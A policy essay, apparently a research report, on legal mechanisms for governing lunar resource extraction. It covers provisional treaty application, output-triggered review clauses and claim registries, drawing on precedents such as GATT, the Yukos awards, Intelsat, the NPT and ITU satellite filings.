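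In 1984 a dispute panel ruled that the exception was a "one-way street", meaning that once a country had brought an old law closer to the GATT rules, it could not return to its earlier position. The case concerned a US copyright rule that protected American printers. Congress had set the rule to expire in 1982, and then postponed the expiry date.

Any government could leave GATT on 60 days' notice, but only four did: China, Lebanon, Syria and Liberia, all by 1953. This record is encouraging for a registry, because a state that left would lose the information and recognition that came with membership. It is a poor guide to whether states would stay in an agreement that limits quantities, because leaving GATT risked losing access to other members' markets, while leaving a cap on lunar ice would let a country extract more.

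### The United States as a provisional seabed member

The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) changed the Law of the Sea Convention's seabed terms. The Assembly adopted it on 28 July 1994, but the convention would take effect on 16 November, too soon for enough states to ratify the changes. Article 7 solved this by making provisional application the default. A state that had voted for the text would apply it from 16 November unless it gave notice that it would not, or that it would decide later. States could also agree to apply it provisionally by signing it or sending a notification. All would apply it "in accordance with their national or internal laws and regulations".

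The UN's *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* lists the states that applied the agreement provisionally. They include all five countries that have made soft landings on the Moon, as well as Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Italy, which have since passed laws on space resources. Brazil, Denmark, Ireland, Portugal, Sweden and Uruguay were among those that opted out. States gave up little by joining at the time. Russia noted in a declaration that experts expected no industrial mining for at least ten to fifteen years.

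The agreement entered into force on 28 July 1996. States that had not yet ratified it could remain provisional members of the International Seabed Authority until that November, and the Authority's council could extend this by up to two years for states making good-faith efforts to join. Provisional members paid dues and could sponsor companies for exploration contracts, but a contract would end if the sponsoring state's membership lapsed before that state ratified.

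The United States signed the agreement in 1994 and remained a provisional member until 16 November 1998, the last possible date. It then lost its seat because the Senate had never approved ratification. Provisional application thus brought the United States into the seabed regime for four years, but neither the deadline nor the risk of losing future contracts led it to ratify. The United States is now preparing to license mining outside the Authority.

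### Russia and the Yukos awards

Russia's experience with the Energy Charter Treaty shows how costly provisional application can become. The treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, opened for signature in December 1994. Article 45 required signatories to apply it provisionally as far as this was consistent with their constitutions, laws and regulations, unless they opted out by declaration. Russia signed, did not opt out and never ratified.

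Between 2003 and 2006, the Russian authorities bankrupted Yukos, then the country's largest oil company, with huge tax claims. Its majority shareholders sought compensation through arbitration under the treaty. Russia argued that the arbitration clause conflicted with Russian law, so it had never applied. In 2009 the tribunal rejected this argument, holding that Russia had to apply the whole treaty unless Russian law ruled out provisional application itself. In 2014 it ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion.

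Dutch courts spent more than a decade on Russia's challenges to the awards. The Hague District Court annulled them in 2016, after comparing the arbitration clause with Russian law. According to The Jerusalem Post, an appeal court reinstated the awards in 2020, the Supreme Court largely agreed in 2021 but sent back one narrow issue, and another appeal court rejected Russia's remaining argument in 2024. The Supreme Court dismissed Russia's final challenge on 17 October 2025 (Meerdink, 2025, *Dutch Supreme Court brings Yukos saga to an end*). With interest, Russia then owed over $65 billion (OSW, 2025, *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’*).

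The shareholders still have to collect the money. In March 2026 the English Commercial Court allowed them to enforce the awards, by then worth more than $66 billion, according to *Yukos arbitration award against Russia* (2026), an announcement by 4 Stone Buildings, whose barristers represented them. Russia appealed. Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit* reports that the Court of Appeal ordered Russia to deposit nearly £1 million because of a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost. In October, two of the former shareholders were asking Belgian courts for access to Russian assets held at the securities depository Euroclear, according to ПРАЙМ's *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские активы в Euroclear* (2026).

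Russia gave notice in August 2009 that it was leaving the treaty, and provisional application stopped 60 days later, but investments made before then remain protected for another 20 years, until October 2029. In 2020 Russia's Constitutional Court declared that the government could not accept this kind of arbitration merely by applying a treaty provisionally.

Other governments also have reason to be wary, since a signature that no parliament had approved led to one of the largest awards ever made. But they still use provisional application, as Britain and the European Union did for their trade agreement in the first four months of 2021. Instead of abandoning it, they are likely to specify in advance which duties apply, which national laws take precedence and who can sue.

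| | GATT | Seabed agreement | Energy Charter Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of provisional application | Two months after the protocol's date | Less than four months after adoption | On signature |
| Entry into force | Never | After two years | After more than three years, but never for Russia |
| Protection for national law | Existing laws that bind the executive | National laws and regulations | Constitution, laws and regulations |
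| Exit | 60 days' notice | No notice period set, and a final date for provisional members | 60 days' notice, with 20 more years of protection for investments |

### A clause for space resources

A treaty on space resources could include the following clause, written here in plain words. Other articles would define the notices, the register and the quantity limit.

1. Each state applies the articles on notification, registration and the quantity limit from the day it signs. A state may decline when it signs, but only for all three together.
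2. If existing law prevents a government from applying an article in full, or gives it too little power to do so, it must explain the problem in writing when it signs. It applies the article as far as it can, asks its legislature for any missing power within a year, and does not make the conflict worse. It may not rely later on a problem it did not declare.
3. A state may stop applying these articles on twelve months' written notice. Until then it must obey the limit, and it must report everything its operators have extracted.
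4. Provisional application ends for a state when the treaty enters into force for it, or five years after the treaty opens for signature, whichever comes first. If the state has not ratified by then, its sites lose any protection that registration gave them.
5. Only states may bring claims under these articles while they apply provisionally.

The all-or-nothing rule in paragraph 1 stops a state from using the register to protect its sites while ignoring the limit. Paragraph 2 follows GATT in letting governments start before they change their laws, but requires them to declare any conflict at the outset. This would avoid the argument that took up years of the Yukos case. Without an exception like this, a state cannot use its own law to excuse a failure to comply. It also cannot easily argue that its consent was invalid, because under the Guide it would have to show that it had obviously violated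 a fundamental rule of its own law by agreeing.

Twelve months' notice is much longer than GATT's 60 days, and the length of notice matters more in an industry that grows quickly. If output could double every year, a rival state with 60 days' warning could expand by only about 12% before the limit stopped binding the departing state. With a year's warning it could double, although it too would have to give notice before exceeding its own limit. Longer notice would protect the remaining states better but make governments more reluctant to sign.

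The limit is also the part a state would least want to apply alone. The GATT protocol avoided this problem by not requiring any of the eight governments to start until all had signed. The space clause could similarly delay the limit until both the United States and China had signed, while notification and registration started immediately.

### Who could accept it under their own law?

In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. But presidents make most binding international agreements as executive agreements, which do not need that vote. These agreements rest on authority from Congress, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. President Truman's government used a trade statute to join GATT, and the 1998 agreement on the International Space Station is also an executive agreement.

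A US president could make a good case for accepting notification and registration this way, because the Senate approved the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 and that treaty already requires the government to supervise its companies and share information about their activities. NASA could report its own sites and require its contractors to do the same.

The quantity limit would be harder. The 2015 space resources statute gives Americans title to what they extract in accordance with US international obligations, so a binding limit would not directly contradict it. But the statute does not authorise any agency to cap a company's output. The president could limit NASA's own extraction and write a cap into its contracts, which might cover most early mining because NASA is likely to be the main customer. A company selling to private buyers would probably not be covered by the cap until Congress passed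 a law.

Senators might also see such an agreement as a way to bypass the Senate. The Commission warns that provisional application is not "a means of bypassing domestic procedures". Even if that objection failed, a later president could give notice to end the agreement without asking Congress.

China, India and Japan all applied the seabed agreement before ratifying it, China for nearly nineteen months, so they have a precedent for provisional application. Luxembourg, Italy and the United Arab Emirates also have one, though a precedent for joining an organisation does not prove that a government can restrict its companies without new legislation. Russian law allows provisional application, but the government must submit the treaty to parliament within six months if ratification requires a statute. The provisional application clause would not let investors sue, so it would avoid the main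 objection that Russia's Constitutional Court raised in the Yukos dispute.

Several Latin American states would probably have to decline provisional application. Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Guatemala and Peru all attached reservations to Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, in most cases because of their constitutions. They could still sign the treaty and take on its duties after ratification. None of them is close to mining the Moon, so their delay would matter little for the quantity limit unless a company moved to one of them to avoid the limit.

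### The time it cannot save

Provisional application shortens the wait after governments agree on a text, but it does not help them agree. According to the UN, the informal talks on the seabed agreement began in July 1990 and ended with its adoption in July 1994. The agreement was then applied provisionally in less than four months, while entry into force took two years.

In an industry that doubled every year, output would have grown sixteenfold during those four years of talks. After adoption, it would have grown by about a quarter before provisional application began, and fourfold by the time the treaty entered into force. Provisional application would therefore have kept most of the growth after adoption from going unregulated, but it would not have covered growth during the talks.

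Governments could save some negotiating time by first agreeing on a short treaty on notification and registration, which could apply from signature while talks on a quantity limit continued. There is no treaty text yet on either subject. The COPUOS draft principles are soft law, so applying them early would create no legal duty.

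## How can rules written in ignorance expire or change on time?

A rule applied provisionally would take effect before anyone knows how much ice the lunar craters hold, so governments will probably get parts of it wrong. They need a way to correct it that keeps pace with the industry. Governments have always used the calendar to time renewals and reviews of treaties on satellites, nuclear weapons and Antarctica. Extraction might double every year, so the amount extracted would need to trigger reviews instead. Governments would also have to decide in advance what happens to the rule if they cannot agree at a review.

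### Four ways to reopen a rule

Suppose a treaty of 2030 lets each state process up to 100,000 tonnes of lunar soil a year. With a fixed expiry, the cap ends in 2050, and anyone who wants to keep one must negotiate it again. With mandatory renewal, the parties must vote by 2050 on whether the cap continues. With a scheduled review, they must meet to discuss the cap, but it stays in force regardless of what they conclude. With a trigger, the change depends on a measurement instead of a date. For example, the cap could start, end or tighten automatically once all operators together process a million tonnes a year.

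### Intelsat's interim agreements

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began on explicitly temporary terms. In the early 1960s, the United States was the only country that had launched such satellites. Congress created a private company, Comsat, in 1962 to set up a worldwide system with other countries. On 20 August 1964, European governments, Canada, Japan and Australia joined the United States in signing interim agreements.

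The terms heavily favoured the United States. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with just over 60% of the votes, and Comsat managed the system. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) limited all later members to a combined 17%, which kept the American share above half and let the United States carry ordinary decisions alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the choice of satellite, also needed support from other members holding 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5%, so if those three sided with the Americans, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it.

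The Europeans accepted these terms because they were promised better ones. Under Article IX, Intelsat's governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. The parties aimed to bring the permanent arrangements into force by 1 January 1970. Whatever form these took, they had to protect members' investments and give every party a chance to help decide general policy.

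American officials had foreseen the bargain. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written for a meeting in Rome that February, said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years". It predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the final structure in return for letting Comsat run the interim one. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for a stronger negotiating position later. The United States cared most about the early decisions. It wanted satellites in high, fixed positions, which could serve developing countries through cheaper ground stations, whereas the telephone company AT&T had been working on a lower-orbiting system, mainly for traffic between rich countries.

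The permanent agreements took much longer than planned. The conference opened in Washington in February 1969, and the head of the American delegation thought one session would be enough. Abbott Washburn, who later led the delegation, recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that the negotiations took 27 months. A compromise package from Japan and Australia broke the deadlock in 1970. The agreement entered into force on 12 February 1973, more than three years after the target date.

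The United States lost control of the organisation under the new terms. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) capped each board member's share of the votes at 40%, however much its country used the system. The board could also act if all but three governors agreed, so the United States needed at least three allies to be sure of blocking a decision. Comsat had to hand over management within six years. The United States had wanted a single global system but accepted that groups of countries could launch regional ones, which Intelsat could advise against but not forbid.

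The interim agreements had no expiry date and, under Article XV, stayed in force until the permanent ones replaced them. This kept the satellites working during the long talks, but it also kept the Americans in control. The United States could even have blocked the change, because the permanent agreements needed ratification by members holding two-thirds of the investment shares, and it held more than half. Washburn thought Comsat's managers gave way because they recognised that an organisation with 69 members, and 79 by the end of the talks, had to evolve. The Americans also depended on those members, since a global network needed ground stations in other countries.

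A state that mines the Moon may not need partners in this way, because it can use the ice at its own base. Its lead might also grow, and if it expects this, it may be less willing to give up later influence. Forethought makes this point about the United States in an international AI project. In an industrial explosion, slower states that agreed to settle the permanent terms later would have a weaker bargaining position each year. They should therefore want any limits on the leader to last, and should grant it only temporary privileges, as Intelsat's members did.

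### The nuclear treaty and the Antarctic ban

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in March 1970, set a date for deciding how long its restrictions would last. It recognises five nuclear-armed states, and all its other parties give up nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, but Italy, West Germany and others were reluctant to give up the option for ever when they could not know what other countries would do. The compromise was a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The treaty did not give the conference the option of ending it.

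In May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, because a majority already supported this. States that wanted faster disarmament obtained reviews every five years, a set of disarmament goals and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The results have been poor. In 1996 governments finished a treaty banning nuclear tests, but it has never entered into force. The Middle East zone does not exist, and the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. The states without nuclear weapons could use the renewal decision as leverage only once. A series of 25-year extensions would have given them another chance in 2020, but would also have made the treaty less secure.

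The Madrid Protocol, which bans mining in Antarctica, will become easier to amend in 2048, but the ban could still be hard to lift. Until then, the states with a vote under the Antarctic Treaty can amend the protocol only unanimously. From 2048, a review conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of the parties, provided this includes three-quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991. But the amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the current voting states have ratified it, including all 26 of the original ones. Any of those 26 could therefore keep the ban in place by not ratifying. The main pressure on such a state is that others could leave the protocol if an adopted amendment failed to take effect.

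### MacAskill's renewal clauses and triggers

MacAskill worries that governments could use advanced AI to make commitments that bind indefinitely. In the *Better Futures* essay for Forethought that also proposes delaying extraction, he therefore suggests that every major new law or institution should need reauthorisation after a period such as 20 years. He finds this especially attractive for issues where people do not yet know enough to decide well, such as the use of space resources. Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal to James Madison in 1789. Jefferson chose 19 years because, by the mortality tables of the time, about half the adults alive when a law passed would be dead by then.

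Twenty years is easy to measure, but a lot could happen in that time if AI speeds up research and industry. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a set amount of computation. If the world's annual computation doubled every year, a limit equal to 20 years of computation at the starting rate would be reached in about four years. Computation is a poor measure of how much ice is left, but it roughly measures how much thinking AI systems have done, so this kind of limit suits a rule whose purpose is to wait for better advice.

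No international body measures the world's computation. Inspectors could estimate it from the number of chips in each data centre and the electricity they use, if governments let them in. A government that wanted to keep the law could hide some of its data centres, and one that wanted it to end could run useless programs. Better software would also get more done with the same amount of computation, so the allowance would have to be corrected regularly.

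MacAskill also proposes "if-then" rules, which governments would agree to now but apply only after a set event. One would start when an intelligence explosion has begun, meaning that AI is rapidly accelerating its own development. Governments that think this will never happen lose nothing by agreeing. But AI companies would be the first to know that it had begun, and a company or country in the lead would have good reason to keep quiet. A treaty could define the event by results on agreed tests, but a company could withhold its best model. An expert panel could decide instead, though its members might disagree for months about whether the explosion had started. MacAskill expects industry to be easier to regulate than software, because factories and power stations are visible and take longer to build.

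His other trigger is the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Statistical agencies could calculate this, but they would first have to agree on what to count. Common estimates already put the space economy at about $600 billion a year, roughly half of 1% of world output. Nearly all of that comes from satellite services, ground equipment, launches and government programmes. Growth in satellite internet could therefore set off the rule before anyone had mined anything. If the agencies counted only extraction, a company that turned its own ice into propellant for its own use could report almost any value, because it would make no sale.

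The percentage could also be misleading when both economies grow quickly. Suppose extraction in space is worth 0.1% of Earth's economy and doubles every six months, while Earth's economy doubles every year. Extraction would take about three years and four months to reach 1% of Earth's economy, and by then it would have grown a hundredfold. If the two grew at the same rate, extraction would never reach 1%, however much material operators removed.

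A physical quantity, such as tonnes of soil processed, avoids these difficulties. Operators could still cheat, by under-reporting to postpone a limit or over-reporting to end one sooner. They could also stay just under the threshold while they built up a large stock of machines, so the treaty should count the capacity of machines on site as well as their output. Reports would also have to be frequent and prompt. If operators report once a year, six months after the year ends, a crossing could go unnoticed for 18 months. By then, an industry that doubles every year would have reached 2.8 times the threshold.

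### Reviews that follow output

The same problem affects any review with a fixed date. If space mining grew by 3.5% a year, as iron use has on Earth, it would be about 19% larger at a five-year review, and delegates would be discussing much the same industry as before. If it doubled every year, it would be 32 times larger by then, and delegates would have to meet every three months to review it after each 19% of growth.

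The table shows how much a five-year interval would miss. The third column assumes that output has grown at the same rate since extraction began.

| Annual growth | Output after five years | Share of all material ever extracted that was taken since the last review | Time for output to grow by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1.2 times | 16% | 12 years |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 38% | 4 years |
| 41% | 5.6 times | 82% | 14 months |
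| 100% | 32 times | 97% | 7 months |

In the last case, nearly all the material ever extracted would have been taken since the previous review. A sensible clause would require a review every five years, or as soon as total annual output had grown by half since the last one, whichever came first. The five-year date would always come first in a slow industry, which is useful because new surveys may show that a rule is wrong even if output has hardly changed. In a fast industry, the parties would meet about every seven months. The output test would need a minimum, such as a total of 100,000 tonnes of soil a year, so that a pilot plant going from 10 tonnes to 15 would not trigger a review.

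But meeting more often does not make governments agree faster. Intelsat's talks took 27 months, long enough for output that doubles every year to grow nearly fivefold. Even the Montreal Protocol's quick adjustments would take more than a year from proposal to effect. To keep up with the fastest growth, the parties would have to decide some consequences in advance. They could agree, for example, that once total output reaches a million tonnes a year, no operator may open a new site or add machines until the next review is complete. An operator that wanted to expand would then want the review to finish quickly, whereas under an ordinary review clause it would benefit from delay.

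### What happens if nobody agrees?

If a restriction lapses unless the parties renew it, a state that wants to mine can build rockets and excavators while it waits, then vote against renewal. A 20-year cap agreed in 2030 would end in 2050. If forecasts of an industrial explosion in the late 2030s or the 2040s are right, the cap could end just when one state is far ahead and the cap matters most.

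If a restriction continues until the parties replace it, anyone who benefits from it can block a change. The beneficiaries might be states with no prospect of mining, which lose little if others have to wait, or the first miners, if the original rules gave them larger shares than latecomers. For example, if a survey found a hundred times more ice than expected, a cap meant to protect a scarce deposit would serve little purpose, but one state could still keep it in force. The states that wanted to mine might then leave the treaty.

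The voting rule affects how serious either problem becomes. The Central Arctic fishing agreement renews automatically unless a state objects, so the state most eager to fish can end it alone. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a majority could decide on extension for everyone, so no single state could end the treaty by refusing to agree. A majority of all states might extend a lunar cap in the same way, but the United States and China would be unlikely to join unless they could leave. A state that objected to an extension would then have to give notice and withdraw openly, which is harder than letting the cap expire.

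For limits on extraction, keeping the existing cap in force is the safer default, because governments can relax a strict cap later but nobody can put the ice back as it was. Delay has drawbacks, though, and companies would reasonably object to a cap that might never move. As a compromise, the cap could rise by a preset 10% a year if the parties cannot agree on anything else. After ten years it would be 2.6 times as high. A fast operator, whose output could grow about a thousandfold in that time, would want a much higher cap, and a strong supporter of the cap would want a lower one, so both would have a reason to keep negotiating.

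Permissions need the opposite default and should lapse unless the parties renew them. The operator then has to come back and make its case, as the United States had to do over Comsat's management of Intelsat. An expiry date might deter investors if it came before a plant had paid for itself. A licence for a set tonnage would handle this better than one for a set number of years, because a slow operator would still have time to recover its costs, while a fast one would have to seek renewal sooner.

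### The review principle at COPUOS

The review clause in COPUOS's draft principles on space resources is very weak. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025) gives the July 2025 text, under which states "may" review the principles through COPUOS in the light of new information as space resource activities evolve, and revise them as circumstances warrant. States can already do this without the clause. It sets no date or threshold for a review, and it gives nobody the task of collecting the figures that would show when one was due. Under the consensus rule, one member could block any revision.

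One working group member proposed somewhat firmer wording, in which industry progress "merits regular reviews". That text would let any COPUOS member propose a revision, but it also sets no interval for reviews. A longer provision lists subjects a revision could cover, including benefit-sharing, licensing, protected areas and a body of experts to advise COPUOS. Freeland and Ahmed placed it among the texts on which the group had no common understanding.

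The wording could still change. The UN space office's page on the talks, *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (UNOOSA), lists further drafts from October and December 2025 and a plan to finish in 2027. At its 2026 session, the group asked for a consolidated version by early September and agreed to hold up to six more meetings before the next session, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026).

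A weak review clause does less harm in soft law than in a treaty, because states can depart from a principle that no longer makes sense. But governments may copy the principles into national licensing laws, where they would be harder to change. The group could replace "may" with a commitment to review the principles every five years, or sooner if output grew by half. That would be a modest request for a body that needs consensus, since states would have to meet and look at the figures but not accept any particular revision.

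## Can a registry of claims prevent a rush without granting ownership?

A review that starts when output has grown by half requires a record of who is extracting what, and where. A registry of claims could provide this and also show operators which sites others plan to use. A registry that only gives notice fits easily within existing law and would prevent some accidental conflicts, but it would not stop two countries from sending machines to the same ridge. Adding a priority right can keep them apart, but people may then file early and build late, as satellite operators have done for decades with radio frequencies. Caps on how much each filer may hold would do more to prevent a rush than the registry itself.

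### Notice or priority?

Suppose a company registers a plan to dig in a certain crater from 2031. Under a notice registry, a rival may still land next to the site. The rival's government must consult first if it has reason to expect harmful interference, and it can hardly claim that it did not know about the site. Under a priority registry, the member states agree to keep their own operators off the site until the company's right ends.

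A notice registry is easy to reconcile with the non-appropriation rule in Article II of the Outer Space Treaty because it creates no new rights. Article XI already commits states to report the locations of their activities as far as they can. A priority right is harder to defend, since it keeps others away from ground that no state may acquire. Supporters can answer that a time-limited right doesn't confer ownership of the ground, much as a mooring permit doesn't confer ownership of the harbour.

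The answer depends on who grants the right and whether it expires. A government that reserved part of the Moon by itself would come close to the "national appropriation" it promised to avoid in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. That term is a poor description of a right that many states grant jointly under rules open to all. But a new treaty setting up such a system could not take away the rights of states that don't join, so they could still rely on the free access guaranteed by Article I of the Outer Space Treaty. And if the holder can renew the right forever, it differs from ownership mainly in name.

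Sundahl (2019), in *An International Registry and Registrar for Priority Rights to Extract Resources*, argues that a registry that only gives notice of operations could achieve nearly as much as an explicit priority right. Each entry would give the operator, the authorising state, and the location, nature and duration of the work. A newcomer would search a map and then move elsewhere, file, or consult the neighbours. Existing operators nearby would receive every new filing and could object, which would trigger consultations. If these failed, the newcomer could withdraw or go ahead and risk paying for any damage. Sundahl thinks the existing duties of due regard and consultation would then protect whoever was there first, even if the registry were voluntary and run by a nonprofit.

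This approach relies on a generous reading of the treaty. Sundahl acknowledges that some lawyers find only a duty to consult in Article IX, not a ban on interference. The approach also protects the first operator indefinitely because, according to Sundahl, limits on time and area would probably need new law. A notice registry that gave this much protection would therefore raise the same Article II problem as a priority right, but without those limits, which could solve it.

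### A register of objects

States already register space objects, but not sites. Under the 1975 Registration Convention, a state that launches an object must enter it in a national registry and report it to the UN. The report gives the launching state, a designator or registration number, the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the object's general function. UNOOSA's *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* requires the Secretary-General to give full and open access to this information.

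The register would do little to help a company choose a crater. States report an object after launch, "as soon as practicable", so the register gives no advance warning. They must also tell the United Nations, as far as feasible, when an object has left Earth orbit, but they don't have to say where on the Moon it landed. States may add information voluntarily, so a government could already report a mine's coordinates without any change to the convention.

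Cutie, Aravindan and Norlen (2023), in *One Small Step*, a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, identify another gap. It is unclear what happens if an operator registers a craft for one purpose, such as landing, and later uses it for another, such as mining. They want states to register in advance the location, timeline and type of each operation on a celestial body. A state would declare whether it intended to extract resources for sale, do research or carry out maintenance. Governments would settle competing claims by negotiation or send them to an agreed third party, such as the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

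Under the proposal, COPUOS could first add the new entries to its voluntary guidelines on the sustainability of space activities, and states could amend the Outer Space Treaty later. But Cutie and colleagues also want registration to establish "usage rights", which voluntary guidelines cannot do. Their plan of action includes no cap on area, no fee and no expiry date, so if a statement of intent were enough to secure a site, a government could register every good crater before it had built a lander.

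### The frequency register and its paper satellites

Governments have made many filings for satellites with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Its Master International Frequency Register records who may use which radio frequencies from which orbits. Article II's ban on appropriation covers orbits as well as celestial bodies, but apart from a few equatorial countries such as Colombia, states have accepted that a place in the register does not amount to appropriation. The register is the best precedent for a priority right on the Moon.

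A government files on behalf of its operator, and the ITU publishes the plan. Governments whose systems might suffer interference then agree on technical terms with the filer, and the ITU records the result. In many frequency bands, the earlier filer has the advantage. Forrester (2026) writes in *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* that later applicants must "get in line" and coordinate with the first filer, even if the first filer has launched nothing.

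Filing is cheap and a good place in the queue is valuable, so governments and companies file for "paper satellites" that they may never launch. In the 1980s and 1990s, the company Tongasat, acting for the Pacific kingdom of Tonga, obtained positions in geostationary orbit and leased them to foreign satellite firms. In *One million (paper) satellites*, Falle, Wright and colleagues searched the ITU's records and found that governments had filed for more than 300 constellations of ten or more satellites between 2017 and 2022. These constellations totalled over a million satellites, about 115 times the number then operating. The largest filing, from Rwanda, was for 337,320 satellites.

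An operator normally has seven years from filing to bring its frequencies into use. Zhang (2022), in *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems*, a presentation from the ITU's radio bureau, explains that one satellite in one orbital plane was enough to do this, even for a system of thousands. In 2019, ITU members therefore added milestones for constellations in certain bands. Under the schedule in ITU's *Non-geostationary satellite systems*, operators must deploy 10% of their satellites within 9 years of filing, 50% within 12 years and all of them within 14.

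An operator that misses a milestone keeps a smaller claim. Its recorded constellation is capped at ten times the number of satellites it has launched at the first milestone, twice that number at the second, and the number in orbit at the third. A company that had filed for 96,714 satellites and launched 5,000 by the first deadline could still hold places for 50,000.

The filing in that example is real. In the last week of December 2025, China filed for more than 200,000 satellites, according to CGTN (2026). Two constellations of 96,714 satellites each made up most of the total, and the same newly registered research institute filed for both. To keep its full claim to either constellation, the institute would have to launch 9,672 of that constellation's satellites by the end of 2034 and 48,357 by the end of 2037. Forrester reports that only about 200 satellites had been launched by June 2026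 for China's Qianfan network, which is already in mass production. The filings still have to pass a technical review, according to *Satellite industry set for rapid expansion* (Cheng and Ma, 2026).

Falle and colleagues doubt that the milestones deter speculation, because governments filed for over 900,000 satellites after adopting them. But the rule had hardly begun to apply when the study appeared. A filing made at the end of 2019 would not face the 10% deadline until the end of 2028, so speculators had not yet lost anything. Still, a nine-year wait is too long for an industry that could double every year. Deadlines can also slip. In October 2026, the satellite company Open Cosmos asked for another year after missing its milestones, according to SatNews' *Open Cosmos Seeks One-Year ITU Regulatory Extension After Missing Constellation Deployment Milestones* (2026).

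Operators have found other ways around the rules. SpaceX spread one generation of its Starlink constellation across about 22 filings, and three countries filed for OneWeb's satellites. Falle and colleagues compare the choice of filing country to flags of convenience in shipping, where owners register vessels in countries with light regulation, though they do not accuse any country of bad faith. They suggest higher fees for large filings and bonds that operators would get back after removing their satellites from orbit. ITU members have so far rejected fees designed explicitly to discourage excess filing.

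The ITU's great advantage is that its members can update the rules at regular conferences, and the changes bind states without another long round of ratifications. The ITU may also become useful for checking lunar claims. Jewett (2026), in *ITU Calls for Spectrum Work to Support Lunar Missions*, reports that members adopted a resolution strengthening its role in radio communications around the Moon. Anyone who runs a lunar plant from Earth needs radio links, so a registry could check a claim against the operator's frequency filings. If a company says it will start digging in a year but has not arranged any frequencies, it probably won't start by then.

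### Pioneer investors on the seabed

The seabed scheme for "pioneer investors" required evidence of serious intent before registration. Governments created it in 1982 through Resolution II of the conference that wrote the Law of the Sea Convention. It allowed a preparatory commission to register claims long before the convention entered into force. Registration gave an investor the exclusive right to explore an area, but not to mine it commercially.

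An applicant had to show that it had already spent at least $30 million on seabed mining work, at least a tenth of it on surveying the area it wanted. The deadline for this spending was the start of 1983 for most applicants and two years later for developing countries. The resolution named France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union as eligible, along with four mining consortia of firms from eight industrial countries.

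The applicant also had to offer an area large enough for two mines, divided into two parts of equal estimated value. The commission chose one part and reserved it for the future International Seabed Authority, which could mine it alone or with developing countries. Because the applicant did not know which part it would keep, it had good reason to divide the area fairly. The Authority also received survey data on the reserved sites that it could not have afforded to collect.

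An investor could hold up to 150,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Greece, and had to give back half within eight years. A report in the legal database vLex lists other duties, including paying a fee of $1 million a year, investing periodically in the site, and helping the Authority with exploration and training. The investors soon tried to soften these terms. Zambia, speaking for African states, insisted that only the details were negotiable, while France, speaking for the four investors registered by then, asked for realism. The 1994 seabed agreement dropped the convention's matching annual fee for contractors.

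India became the first registered pioneer investor in August 1987, and France, Japan and the Soviet Union followed that December. They had applied several years earlier, but the Soviet claim overlapped with the French and Japanese ones, and the three governments did not settle the boundaries until 1986. China, South Korea and Interoceanmetal, a group of mostly eastern European states, registered in the 1990s. The American-led consortia never registered, because they could get licences under national law.

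The scheme prevented overlapping claims among its members for decades, even though it began without a treaty in force. It was less successful at making members work their sites or leave. The International Seabed Authority's *Plans de travail relatifs à l'exploration* (1998) records that the investors' exploration plans came before the Authority in 1998. The investors exchanged their registrations for contracts, but the time limits proved easy to extend. The French contract began in June 2001 and, after extensions, ran to June 2026, according to the Authority's *ISA Contract for Exploration* (2024). India's contract of 2002 was still running in December 2025, according to the Ministry of Earth Sciences' *Parliament Question* (2025). The area limit did work as written. India gave up half its original area, and the Ministry's *Exploration of Polymetallic Nodules* (2025) puts its current holding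 at 75,000 square kilometres.

### The Hague Building Blocks

The most developed proposal for priority rights in space came from the Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group, which had about 30 members and observers from governments, industry, universities and civil society. In November 2019 it adopted twenty "building blocks" for an international framework. Luxembourg and the Netherlands later submitted them to COPUOS, and their *Building blocks for the development of an international framework* (2024) contains the full text.

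Under Building Block 7, an operator could obtain a priority right to search for resources, recover them, or both, for a maximum time and over a maximum area. The right would begin when it was registered in a public international registry, and other states would recognise it. A separate database would hold advance notices of work, safety measures, and lists of heritage and scientific sites. When an operator finished, its state would report that the work had ended, the condition of the site, and anything left there.

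The building blocks give no figures for how long each right would last or how large an area it would cover. Both would depend on "the specific circumstances" of the project. This flexibility is reasonable, since Sundahl notes that a patch of scarce lunar ice might need small claims, while a claim to an asteroid that rarely comes near the Earth might have to last a hundred years. But the building blocks do not specify who would decide what the circumstances justify. They also include no fee, no work deadlines and no limit on how many rights one operator may hold. They rule out compulsory sharing of money, and under them states should take particular account of pioneer operators. As written, they would secure a miner's position better than they would prevent a rush.

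### Are safety zones claims?

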